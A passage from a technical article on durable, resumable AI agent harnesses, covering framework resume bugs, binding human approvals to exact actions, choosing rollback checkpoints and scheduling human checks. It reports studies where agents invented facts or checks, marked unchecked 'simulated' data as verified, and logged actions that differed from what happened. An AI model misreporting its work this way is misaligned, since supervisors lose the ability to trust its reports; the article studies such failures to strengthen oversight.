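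A compensating action is itself an external effect, so it can fail. It also needs its own key, because reversing an entry twice leaves the accounts wrong in the other direction. The harness should also check what has happened since the original action. If a colleague has already paid the wrong invoice, reversing the entry does not recover the money.

### The Resume Contract

These methods depend on the underlying framework resuming where the engineer expects. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, tested this in *Resume Means Resume*. He first set out six properties, which he calls the Resume Contract.

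| Property | Meaning | A violation in the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A resumed run continues from the last saved state, or rebuilds that state from the log without repeating effects. | After a crash at invoice 150, the agent starts with an empty work record. |
| Effect exactly-once | However often a run stops and resumes, each effect happens no more than once on a branch. | The accounts contain a second entry for invoice 149. |
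| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately returns to a question and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer. | The supervisor changes "accept the bank details" to "reject", and the new branch accepts them. |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save a state that breaks its own data format. | A checkpoint holds the word "unknown" where the format requires an amount, and the run fails days later. |
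| Consume-once | One pause accepts one answer, and a repeated delivery of that answer has no effect. | A double click sends two e-mails. |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records skip and repeat the same steps. | One restart skips invoice 150, and another from the same files enters it again. |

A framework that never resumed anything would satisfy all six, so Khan adds a requirement that runs eventually finish.

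Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose the supervisor's "yes" arrives twice. The second "yes" should do nothing if the network delivered one answer twice, but it should start a new branch if the supervisor wants a second one from the same question. Khan proved that no framework can always get both cases right if the two messages look the same. An answer therefore has to carry a mark that distinguishes a request for a new branch from a repeated delivery.

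### Tests of five frameworks

Khan then ran small fixed programs on five frameworks and counted their effects in a record kept outside the framework. He pinned each framework's version because the behaviour changes between releases.

| Framework | After a crash | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Runs completed work again, although it had saved the result | Ignores a second, different answer; saves invalid state without an error |
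| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Runs completed work again, although its documentation promises otherwise | Not tested on the other properties |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | With its usual method of waiting for a person, repeats the code before the wait, as documented | A two-step design passed every property tested |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Cannot resume if the crash came in the middle of a step | Resumes correctly after a crash between steps |
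| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not tested with a crash; restoring saved state repeated no effects | Rejects damaged state with an error |

LangGraph doesn't repeat completed work when a run continues after an approval pause, but it may do so after a crash. A team that tests only the approval pause would miss this. Khan tested a two-step program that saves five times, stopping it after each save. In all four cases where the run was unfinished, the resumed run repeated an effect.

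CrewAI's fault is harder to detect. After the crash, it rebuilt its state from the initial values and reran the finished step, so its own counter was correct but the outside record showed the effect twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice and CrewAI's state would still have looked correct. Anyone auditing a resumed run therefore has to check the accounting system as well as the framework.

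In the three frameworks that store a paused run, a crash during the wait for approval lost nothing, and the approved effect happened exactly once.

### One approval used several times

LangGraph also handled a late duplicate correctly, ignoring a second delivery of the approval after a run had finished. But when two processes received the same approval at the same time, as might happen when a web server retries a click, each found the approval request still open and acted on it. The effect happened twice in each of ten tests. With sixteen processes, it happened sixteen times. Over 400 tests with between two and sixteen processes, Khan counted 2,628 effects where there should have been 400.

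An action can be duplicated until the step after the approval ends, because LangGraph does not treat the question as answered before then. When the step took two seconds, four processes that started within a second of one another all acted. When it took almost no time, spreading the starts over a tenth of a second removed most of the duplicates. If the model writes an e-mail after the approval, which may take half a minute, a second click during that time can send a second e-mail. The model should finish writing the e-mail before the supervisor sees it, so that only the sending remains after approval.

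Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it acts, and the database accepts only one claim. The first version made the claim when LangGraph saves the answer. It failed because LangGraph does this in the background while the step is already running, so the second process had acted before its claim was refused. The second version makes the claim when a process loads the checkpoint. The effect then happened exactly once in every test on two kinds of database, including when the competing processes ran on two machines.

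The repair is part of REMIT, a package that sits between LangGraph and its database, but engineers have to switch it on. LangGraph uses the same operation to load a paused run and to view it, so a dashboard could take the claim unless its request is marked as read-only. If the process that took the claim dies before sending anything, and no other process may act on the approval, the supplier gets no e-mail. The harness should let a new process take over the claim, look for the e-mail in the sent mail, and send the stored request under the original key if it is not there.

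Another option is a durable execution engine such as DBOS, which logs the result of each step in a database. DBOS passed every test that Khan ran on it. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval, but that delay hardly matters if the approval took two days to arrive.

Khan gave a computer-checked proof that a reference model of a resuming framework has all six properties for runs of any length. He also used a model checker, a program that visits every state a model can reach. With ten steps and up to four crashes, it visited 7.4 million states and found no violations. When he built known faults into the model one at a time, the checker found a violation each time. Both results concern the model. The findings about the five frameworks are measurements, valid for the versions and program paths he tested, and they do not show how often users run into these faults.

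Most of the measurements involved no language model, so they can be repeated exactly. In a smaller set with live models, LangGraph repeated the first answer and ignored the second in all 80 runs with two Claude models. For REMIT, Khan verified the function that decides which steps to skip after a crash, but no proof connects the full model to the compiled package.

### Binding an approval to one action

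Consume-once limits how often a run can use an approval, but not what the run does with it. If the harness stores only "e-mail approved" and the model then rewrites the e-mail, the supplier receives a version that nobody has read.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a program outside the agent that takes the actual request, shows it to the person for approval and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. Just before execution, the program computes the hash again and refuses any action that does not match. The prototype refused all three substituted actions that Weng tried, which shows little beyond the fact that the comparison works. The design also assumes, but does not enforce, that every important action passes through this program and that the agent can neither alter nor answer the approval screen. For example, the check would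 miss mail that the agent sent by another route.

The supervisor also has to understand the request. Holloran advises against showing the agent's own explanation, because the model that wrote it also chose the action. The screen should show the real values and a consequence calculated by ordinary code. A line such as "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" exposes an error that "I'm processing the customer's refund" would hide.

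This is easier for some tools than for others. With an e-mail tool, a supervisor can read the recipient, subject and text. Weng's prototype for explaining shell commands marked 87% of 28,798 examples of ordinary use as impossible to inspect.

Online payments in Europe already work in a similar way. The rules tie a payment code to the amount and payee that the payer sees, and changing either makes the code invalid, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). For agents, they add that an approval should expire and permit at most one execution. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, also ties each approval to one exact action.

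The harness therefore needs an approval identifier that changes whenever the text changes and an idempotency key that stays the same. It compares them to decide what to do.

| Situation | Key | Fingerprint | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It retries after a crash | Same | Same | Looks for the e-mail, then sends the stored request if necessary |
| The model has rewritten the e-mail | Same | Different | Refuses the new text and keeps the stored one, or asks for a new approval |
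| The agent wants to send a reminder in the same words | New | Same | Asks again, because the first approval is used up |
| A corrected invoice contains a new disagreement | New | Different | Treats it as a new e-mail with its own approval |

In the second row, if the outcome of the first e-mail is unknown, the harness should find it out before prompting the supervisor about a new text. Otherwise it may send a "corrected version" of an e-mail that has already arrived. A receiving system that recognises the key may also return the result of the old request, which would lead the agent to treat the new wording as sent when it was not.

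Exact binding can be tedious when 20 e-mails differ only in an invoice number and an amount. Kodathala and colleagues allow a broader approval that specifies which fields may vary, the limits on each, the number of uses and an expiry date. The supervisor could approve one template for ten e-mails this week, with the amounts taken from the accounting system and each address from the supplier's existing record. The agent could then fill in the amount but not choose another recipient.

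If the supervisor refuses an e-mail, the harness should pass on a short reason, such as "the supplier has already corrected this". Without one, the agent may propose the same e-mail again.

### What to check again after the wait

An approval can match the request exactly and still be out of date. In the section "Durable is not the same as correct" of *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash describes a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price. Even a perfect checkpoint then restores the situation as it was two days earlier.

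| What to recheck | The invoice e-mail | The stock order |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Do the totals still differ? Has a colleague already written to the supplier? | Does the quoted price still hold? Is the part still short? |
| Permissions | May this supervisor still approve e-mails, and may the agent's account still send them? | Is the order still within the manager's spending limit? |
| Approval | Is it unused, unexpired and for this exact text? | Is it unused, unexpired and for this price and quantity? |
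| Code | Has anyone changed the e-mail tool or the comparison of totals? | Has anyone changed how the agent reads quotes? |

Suppose the manager approves 1,000 parts at $9.80 each, and the price has risen to $10.40 by the time the run resumes. The order would now cost $600 more, which the approval does not cover. If the agent asks again, it may wait another two days while the price moves further. The manager could avoid some of these delays by approving any price up to $10.00, which would add at most $200 to the cost. The agent would still have to ask at $10.40.

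The price can also change between the recheck and the order, so the agent should put the limit in the order itself if the supplier's system allows it. That system then rejects the order if it cannot fill it at $10.00 or less. This is another conditional write, carried out by the supplier. In Prakash's example, the supplier may also raise the price after the order is in, ask a question or never answer. No check before the order can catch these, so the agent has to treat each one as a new event. Cancelling the order would be a compensating action with its own approval.

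Permissions can change while a request sits in a queue. Holloran gives the example of a support worker who approves a $5,000 refund that they could not have issued themselves. The harness should check that the approver has the right to perform the action when it is executed, rather than rely on the permissions they had when they approved it.

An approval's expiry date should depend on whichever fact behind it will go out of date first. If a supplier's quote is valid for seven days, an approval that lasts a month is too long. When an approval expires, the harness should keep it in the log as unused and return the item to the supervisor with the reason, so that nobody mistakes the expiry for a refusal.

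Changed code is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the change may be in someone else's software. Version 2 of pydantic-graph removed the functions that store and restore a run, so a team that upgraded during a pause would have no built-in way to resume it. LangGraph users reported faults in some 1.1 releases that made completed work run again after a pause, and Khan found that 1.2.9 no longer had them. The Resume Contract does not cover state saved by an older version. Under Khan's rule, someone must explicitly convert such state before any run resumes from it, because a framework that converts it silently may produce an invalid state that nobody notices.

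The simplest policy is to keep the old version running until its last paused run has finished. If approval requests expire after seven days, no run waits longer than that for any one approval. If a security fix makes the upgrade urgent, an engineer can convert the stored runs and ask the supervisor to approve the open requests again. For one e-mail about invoice 110, a second approval takes less time than explaining a duplicate e-mail to the supplier.

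## Choosing where to restart after a failure

After a crash, the harness can usually load the newest checkpoint, because the machine failed and the work itself was sound. If the work went wrong, the newest checkpoint probably contains the mistake. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, therefore separate the newest saved state, s, from the newest state that is fit for reuse, ℓ. If B is the set of stored checkpoints and "max" picks the most recent one, then

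$$s = \max B, \qquad \ell = \max\{\,b \in B : b \text{ is fit for reuse}\,\}$$

A checkpoint is fit for reuse if the task's rules and the evidence at the time of the failure support continuing from it. Its fitness can change after it is saved, for example because an approval expires, so the harness has to check fitness when the failure happens, and sometimes no checkpoint qualifies.

### An approved version and a rejected one

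In Zhang and Liu's example, an agent editing a document saves version A, which passes review. It then tries another edit and saves version B, which fails a required check. Then a tool call fails. The agent should resume from A if A's approval still applies and the rules allow another attempt at the tool call. Restarting the whole task would repeat the approved work in A, and restoring the newest checkpoint would bring back the edit that failed its check.

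An agent that resumes from B may still repair it and deliver a good document, so a good result does not prove that the agent restarted from the right place.

| Did the restart follow the rules? | Does the final document pass? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent resumed from A and finished. |
| No | Yes | The agent resumed from B and repaired it. The good result hides the wrong choice. |
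| Yes | No | The agent resumed from A and failed again, or it rightly stopped and asked for help. |
| No | No | The agent resumed from B and never repaired it. |

Zhang and Liu built four scripted tests around the second row. In each test, an agent saved an acceptable version of a document or table, then saved a version that a check or rule excluded, and then ran into a failure. In all four tests, a harness that always restores the newest checkpoint selected the excluded version, while a harness that first looks up which versions are acceptable selected the right one. Both harnesses restored the selected version exactly and ended with a result that passed the final check.

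They then made 20 paired comparisons with text from a language model. In each, the model rewrote an approved document and left out required content, such as a heading or a citation. After a formatting tool wrote to the file and timed out, one harness always restored the rejected version and the other always restored the approved version. The model went on to repair all 40 files.

Each harness did what Zhang and Liu had programmed it to do, so the tests don't measure how often agents restart from the wrong place. They do show that a team cannot tell the two harnesses apart by testing only final results.

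The choice of restart point can matter even if the document came out right in the paired tests. The fault in those tests was a missing piece of text, which an exact comparison could find and the model could put back. If the rejected version had also contained a wrong figure that no check covers, the repair would probably have left that figure in place.

Zhang and Liu also tested whether their harness could recognize when the agent should not continue at all. They made six groups of three cases, each group starting from identical data. In the first case of each group, the checkpoint's evidence was still valid and the harness had to continue. In the second, all the evidence had expired. In the third, the checkpoint was still good, but an external effect had an unknown outcome, which ruled out every way of continuing. The harness decided correctly in all 36 runs. It had to continue in 12 of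 them, so a harness that always stopped would not have had a perfect score.

### From the failure to a restart point

The choice of a restart point takes five steps:

1. Locate the step where the fault entered.
2. List the checkpoints from before that step.
3. Drop every checkpoint whose checks or approvals no longer hold.
4. Look up the external effects that the agent has released since the remaining checkpoints.
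5. Retry, replan, roll back or hand the run to a person.

It is hard to find the step where a run first went wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs but the decisive step in 14.2%. In a 2026 collection of 2,518 human-annotated runs, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in under a third. The model that annotated runs for Wang and colleagues did better. It picked the exact step that people had labelled in 40 of 88 runs and came within one step in 52, although its task was to find the earliest fault and the human labels marked the decisive one.

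The harness does not always need the exact step. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, first have a model name a short stretch of the run, from checkpoint l to checkpoint u, that probably contains the cause. The model then compares summaries of the checkpoints in that stretch and looks for

$$r^{*} = \max\{\, i \in [l,u] : \text{checkpoint } i \text{ is free of the cause of the failure} \,\}$$

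The two-stage search finds the latest checkpoint that removes the problem, so it keeps as much good work as possible. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory, agents that used this search succeeded more often and in fewer steps than agents that picked a checkpoint in one go or always returned to the start.

For a job with many similar items, a supervisor can find where a lasting fault began by repeatedly halving the range to search. Suppose the mistake about tax comes to light at invoice 170. The supervisor checks invoice 85, finds the mistake there too, checks invoice 42, and so on. Eight checks are enough to find the first bad invoice and take 24 minutes, while checking all 170 would take eight and a half hours. The method works only if every invoice after the first bad one is also wrong. If the fault comes and goes, the search can end in the wrong place, and it may be quicker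 to ask someone who knows the system for a diagnosis.

Once the supervisor knows that the mistake began at invoice 36, the second and third steps are mostly a matter of looking things up:

| Checkpoint | Can the agent restart from it? |
|---|---|
| After invoices 36 to 170 | No, because the agent's notes contain the mistake about tax. |
| After invoices 34 and 35 | No, because they treat a supplier's new bank details as approved, and the supervisor has since withdrawn that approval. |
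| After invoice 33 | Yes. This is the newest checkpoint fit for reuse. |

An agent that restarts from before the last good checkpoint repeats work it had already done correctly. Zhang and Liu tested this with scripted tasks that failed at the second, fourth or eighth step. Starting again from the beginning took 2, 4 and 8 extra actions respectively, while resuming from the last good checkpoint took only one.

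The fourth step matters because restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint does not restore the accounting system. The system still holds 170 entries, so the agent has to compare the entries for invoices 34 to 170 with the scans and must not enter those invoices again. The 135 suppliers who received a wrong e-mail need a correction.

The last step depends on where the fault lies:

| Situation | What the harness does |
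|---|---|
| The action failed, the state is sound, and nothing outside has changed. | Retries from the newest checkpoint |
| The state is sound, but the approach cannot work. | Keeps the state and asks the agent for a new plan |
| The state contains the fault. | Rolls back to the newest checkpoint fit for reuse |
| The instructions are wrong, an effect has an unknown outcome, or no checkpoint qualifies. | Hands the run to the supervisor |

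Some failures need a smaller correction than a rollback. If the accounting system rejects an entry because last month's books are closed, an agent that returns to an earlier invoice will get the same rejection. When an action keeps having no effect, Yu and colleagues instruct their reviewing model to look first for a missing precondition and to let the agent continue so that it can meet that precondition. Rolling back is also the wrong remedy when the agent believes something its own notes contradict, because the notes survive the rollback.

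### When later work relies on the faulty step

Sometimes other parts of the run have already used the result of the step that failed. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the second picks a time and sends the invitations. The first subtask turns out to have read an outdated copy of a calendar. The software can restore that subtask and run it again, but the invitations already name a time that may not be in the new list.

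DART, their recovery software, goes through four questions before it undoes part of a run:

- Which subtask failed?
- At which points could that subtask resume without disturbing the rest of the run?
- Which saved checkpoints correspond to those points?
- Has finished later work used the subtask's result, or would the rollback cross an effect that the rules forbid undoing?

DART restores the latest checkpoint that passes. If none passes, it blocks the partial rollback and runs the whole task again. For the scheduling assistant, it would block the partial rollback because the invitations rely on the list of times.

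Often a later checkpoint within the same subtask avoids the problem. DART saves one checkpoint when a subtask starts and another when part of its result is final. Yang and colleagues tested this in three kinds of task where the choice of checkpoint mattered, and counted the actions that the agent had to repeat:

| Task | Whole task again | Back to the start of the subtask | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
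| Navigation | Succeeded, 18 actions | Failed | Succeeded, 1 action |
| Scheduling form | Succeeded, 29 actions | Failed | Succeeded, 1 action |
| Diagnosis | Succeeded, 16.5 actions | Failed | Succeeded, 2 actions |

A simpler method that restores a snapshot from before the subtask also worked for navigation and diagnosis, taking 4 or 5 actions. A recovery method built on LangGraph's checkpoints handled the navigation case but failed on the scheduling form. In ordinary failures, where no later work could be lost, DART did about as well as the simpler restores. Yang and colleagues also audited 47 recovery decisions, in which DART had allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. They found no unsafe rollbacks or needless blocks.

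These results depend on preparation that many agents lack. DART works with agents whose steps follow an explicit diagram of states, and engineers must specify in advance what each subtask reads and produces, and which of its effects the software may undo. The tests also used failures that produced a clear signal, such as errors and timeouts, so they don't cover a mistake that nobody notices for 135 invoices.

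DART's fallback of running the whole task again also needs care in live work, although Yang and colleagues call it "always safe". A second run of the scheduling assistant could send a second set of invitations unless the harness prevents repeated effects. Handing the case to the supervisor is a better default when the first run has already affected anything outside the sandbox.

The invoice job needs a simple version of the same rule. Suppose the agent creates a supplier record at invoice 12 and uses it again for invoices 40 and 95. If the record is wrong and the harness undoes only invoice 12, invoices 40 and 95 will point to a supplier record that no longer exists. If each work item lists the records it created and the records it used, the harness can find both later invoices before it undoes anything. It can then have the agent correct the record in place or redo all three invoices.

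### Taking notes back to the checkpoint

An agent restored to an earlier state has no memory of what happened next. Given the same conversation and files, it may well make the same choice again. Two systems from 2026 therefore restore the environment but let the agent keep notes on the failed attempt.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the files in the agent's working directory at every model call. The agent gets one tool that lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what followed each, and another that returns to one of them. To go back, the agent must write a note about what it tried and what it now knows to be wrong. The software restores the conversation and the files to the same moment, reads the earlier replies and tool results from a log so that nothing runs twice, and adds the notes from all the abandoned attempts. It cannot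 undo network requests or calls to outside services.

One of their test tasks was to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were malformed on purpose and had to stay that way. The agent ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. What happened next depended on how the agent recovered:

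- **Continuing from the damaged state:** the agent made new malformed files, but their contents differed from the originals. It passed 9 of 10 checks.
- **Starting again from the beginning:** each restart brought back the six files but threw away the library repairs. None of 26 attempts passed every check.
- **AgentRewind:** the agent returned to the moment before cataloguing, kept the repairs, chose the right mode and passed all ten checks.

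The task comes from MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments that Zhuang and colleagues built. After each submission, a program told the agent the first check it had failed, and a run ended after five failures in a row at the same check. These are the shares of assignments that two OpenAI models completed:

| Strategy after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
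| Start again with a record of past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety model reviewing every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, AgentRewind's lead over starting again could be chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, its gain over continuing was smaller. AgentRewind scored 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting again. Zhuang and colleagues also copied 50 failed runs so that continuing and AgentRewind would begin from the same broken states. Continuing rescued 4 of the runs, and AgentRewind rescued 15.

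MettleBench somewhat favours rewinding because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, such as overwriting a source file. An outside program also alerted the agents when they were stuck, and supervised agents often lack such a program. The runs had no limit on tokens or time, so the table does not show how much of either the extra successes required.

The tests most useful to someone building such a system removed one part at a time. When GPT-5.4 went back without its notes, its success rate fell to 51.2%. When the conversation went back but the files did not, it fell to 43.9%. An agent that simply continued had a 62.2% success rate, so on these tasks, going back without the notes or without the files was worse than not going back. Restoring the files but leaving the conversation as it was gave 65.9%, slightly better than continuing.

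Yu and colleagues give the agent less control. It can ask to go back, but a separate model call reviews the request and may refuse it. The same reviewer also inspects the run every four to eight steps, sooner if the run looks doubtful. With this combination, an agent using DeepSeek-V3 completed 76.8% of tasks in ScienceWorld, compared with 73.4% when only its own requests led to a review. When the reviewer inspected the run at a fixed interval as well as on request, the agent completed only 69.0%, even though there were more reviews and more rollbacks.

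Their notes for the restored agent have four parts: the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the latest attempt failed. The facts and achievements accumulate, while each new explanation of failure replaces the old one. The instructions for writing the notes are strict because the restored agent tends to follow them exactly. Each explanation must state the condition under which the action failed, since a bare "X does not work" would make the agent avoid X everywhere. The instructions also forbid calling something impossible just because one search failed.

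In the invoice job, "comparing totals does not work" would be a harmful note. A better one is "on scans that show the amount before tax first, the last attempt mistook that figure for the total". The notes should not be the record of what the accounting system now contains, because the log of external effects is more reliable.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with five others on three sets of tasks: household chores, science experiments and general questions that require tools. The table gives average success rates.

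| Model | Best other method | Rollback with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 43.9% (notes without rollback) | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% (no recovery method) | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.5% (notes without rollback) | 76.5% |

Yu and colleagues' method was outscored in one of the nine combinations of model and task set. On the general questions, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52.6% with notes alone and 50.7% with their method. They suggest that a limit of 24 steps left too little room to benefit from going back. In ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.5% with notes alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both, so most of the gain came from using them together. The agents rolled back only about once per task.

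In both systems a model picks the checkpoint, and neither system includes Zhang and Liu's test of whether old approvals still hold. The harness can run that test first and offer the model only the checkpoints that pass. It should also count each rollback towards the item's attempt limit and store the count where a rollback does not reset it.

### A checkpoint can preserve a bad plan

A rollback helps only if the cause of the failure came after the checkpoint. Even then, the agent may make the same mistake again. Restoring its state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, mainly because the fault lay in a plan, task description or stopping rule that a restored agent would have followed again. The faults began in these ways:

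| What went wrong first | Runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| An invented fact, result or check | 25 |
| A misread or ignored observation | 10 |
| A faulty handover between agents | 8 |
| A fault in a tool or its interface | 7 |
| A defective task description | 4 |
| A fault in an outside system | 1 |

In 13 runs, the fault arose during task setup. In 10 of these, the agent managing a team had passed on a garbled or different task, so every later checkpoint of the team's work contained the wrong task.

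Better information would not always have helped. Contrary evidence was present in 68 of the runs, but agents rarely used it. In 41 of these, it was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the fault entered, so an agent restored to that moment would have had it in the record and could have ignored it again.

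Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the agent ended up in the same loop. This fits the results of Zhuang and colleagues, where agents did much better when they had to write down which assumption had failed.

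Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards could have both detected the fault and acted on it. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent didn't use would have done so in 70 runs, and a written task definition fixed at the start would have done so in 64. A checkpoint would have done so in one, because something else usually has to detect the fault before restoring a checkpoint can help.

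The harness can also mislead people looking for the fault. In the 25 Magentic-One runs where a content filter stopped the directing agent and the harness supplied the answer, human annotators blamed a different agent 21 times, most often the one that browses the web. Anyone following their labels would have restarted the wrong agent. An engineer should therefore check how the run ended before looking for a faulty step. Restoring the newest checkpoint might not help either, because the same conversation could trigger the filter again.

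The finding about the content filter comes from a simple text search. The other figures depend on a language model's annotations, and nobody has measured how often people would agree with those annotations. The runs come from collections published in 2025, and newer agents may fail in other ways. Almost none of the runs touched a shared system, so they can't be used to estimate how often an external effect would have blocked a restart.

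Even so, the study gives a good reason to save a checkpoint before the agent makes its plan. Suppose the agent decides at the start to match invoices to suppliers by name alone, and two suppliers have the same name. Every checkpoint from invoice 1 onwards contains that plan, so restoring any of them will repeat the mix-up. From a checkpoint that holds only the task and the supervisor's instructions, the agent can plan again, given a note that names are not unique. If the harness stores the plan as a separate record with its assumptions, the supervisor can also see which finished invoices relied on the wrong assumption.

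The harness should also count how often it has restored each checkpoint. The selector that Yu and colleagues use takes this count as input and favors checkpoints with fewer failed restarts. If two restarts from invoice 33 end in the same mix-up, the harness should go back to the checkpoint before the plan. If the mix-up came from the supervisor's own instruction to match by name, no checkpoint is early enough, and the supervisor has to change the instruction before the agent continues.

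## Deciding when a person should check

A restart takes less time when someone, often the supervisor, notices the fault early. Checking each of the 200 invoices as the agent finishes it would catch a fault at once, but it takes ten hours. A single check at the end takes a few minutes if all is well. But if the agent began to misread totals at invoice 36, the supervisor has to find that point among the 200 invoices, and the agent has to redo 165 of them. The best times to check usually lie between these extremes and depend on how often the agent goes wrong and how long each part of the recovery takes.

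Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, turn this choice into a calculation for one person supervising one task.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

They began by watching eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people dealt with errors in the same four stages:

1. **Confirm:** compare the latest screen with the result they wanted.
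2. **Diagnose:** if it looks wrong, go through the steps from the beginning until they find the first wrong one.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent what went wrong at that step.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

In the 40 trials, people reached the diagnosis stage in 35 and the correction stage in 33. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. Reading the agent's list of actions was often not enough, because the list could differ from what had happened. One agent reported clicking on 4 July as a travel date, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

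The model built on these observations makes strong assumptions. Each result is assumed to be clearly right or wrong, and a person who looks at it is assumed to be able to tell which. The model also assumes that one wrong step makes every later step wrong until somebody corrects it. Once a step passes a check, all earlier steps count as correct too, so a later search can start from there.

### The expected time of a schedule

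Suppose the task has N steps, the supervisor has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to a correct finish is

$$T(i,j) = c_j + P_{i,j}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{i,m}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V(m-1)\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- c_j is the time to confirm the state after step j.
- d_k is the time to inspect step k during diagnosis.
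- f_m is the time to explain the correction of step m.
- r_k is the time the agent needs to redo step k.
- p_k is the chance that the agent gets step k right, if everything before it is right.
- P_{i,j} is the chance that all steps from i + 1 to j are right, which is the product of their p_k.
- F_{i,m} is the chance that step m is the first wrong one, which is P_{i,m−1}(1 − p_m).
- V(i) is the shortest expected time left after step i, which is the smallest T(i,j) over all later steps j. After the last step, V(N) is zero.

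The supervisor spends time on confirmation at every check. If the work is right, the task continues from step j. If step m was the first mistake, the supervisor inspects the steps up to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. Only the steps before m are now certain, so the task continues from m − 1. The formula leaves out the first run of each step because that takes the same time under every schedule.

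A computer solves the formula backwards. After step N − 1, the only possible next check is at the end, so V(N − 1) follows directly. With that value, the computer can compare the two possible next checks after step N − 2, and so on back to the start. This method, called dynamic programming, works out the best continuation from each step once and reuses it. The computer can leave the time for explaining corrections out of the comparison, since every mistake needs a correction no matter when somebody finds it.

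### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time.

The last interval is simple enough to solve by hand. With four steps verified, the supervisor checks after step 5, which takes 1 unit. There is a 15% chance that the step is wrong. In that case the supervisor inspects it (1 unit), the agent redoes it (1 unit), and both are back where they started, with x units still expected:

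$$x = 1 + 0.15(2 + x), \qquad x = \frac{1.3}{0.85} \approx 1.53$$

With three steps verified, there is a choice. Checking after step 4 and again after step 5 takes 3.06 units on average. For a single check after step 5, the expected time y is

$$y = 1 + 0.15(3 + y) + 0.85 \times 0.15\,(3 + 1.53), \qquad y \approx 2.39$$

The single check is better. The same comparison for the earlier steps gives the full schedule:

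| Steps verified so far | Best next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The supervisor should check after step 2, because the first two steps are the least reliable, and again at the end. If the first check shows that step 2 went wrong, only step 1 is known to be correct, and the next check comes after step 3. This schedule takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for checking after every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end.

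The published diagram for this example shows the same schedule. It labels each row by the next step to run, so its row 1 matches the bottom row above, where nothing has been verified.

### The test with 48 people

The researchers then compared the model's schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants used both schedules to supervise three kinds of agent: one that filled a shopping cart, one that edited images and one that played the cooking game Overcooked. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred to check at the end. With the intermediate checks, average task time fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%).

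The effect of intermediate checks on time depended heavily on where the agent went wrong. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. So the average depends partly on where the researchers put the errors.

The study simulated its agents by showing participants prepared screens with fixed delays. The agent made a mistake in every trial used to compare times. Intermediate checks can only add time when an agent makes no mistake, so the average saving over all runs would be smaller than 13.54%.

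A shorter task also does not save an equal amount of a person's attention. The agent's execution took 78% of the total time, confirming 13% and diagnosing 9%. With intermediate checks, people confirmed more often, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because there was less to review. Most of the time saved came from the agent redoing less work.

The study did not include a simpler intermediate schedule, such as a check every four steps. When Zhou and colleagues simulated randomly placed checks at different frequencies, the best frequency did almost as well as their model. A team that checks about the right number of times therefore loses little by placing the checks less carefully, at least when all steps are about equally reliable.

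### Wider spacing for better agents

The study's reliability figures predate current models. The study assumes that the agent gets 87.5% of steps right in shopping, 91% in image editing and 93% in Overcooked, so only about a third of runs finish without an error. That matched benchmark results from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

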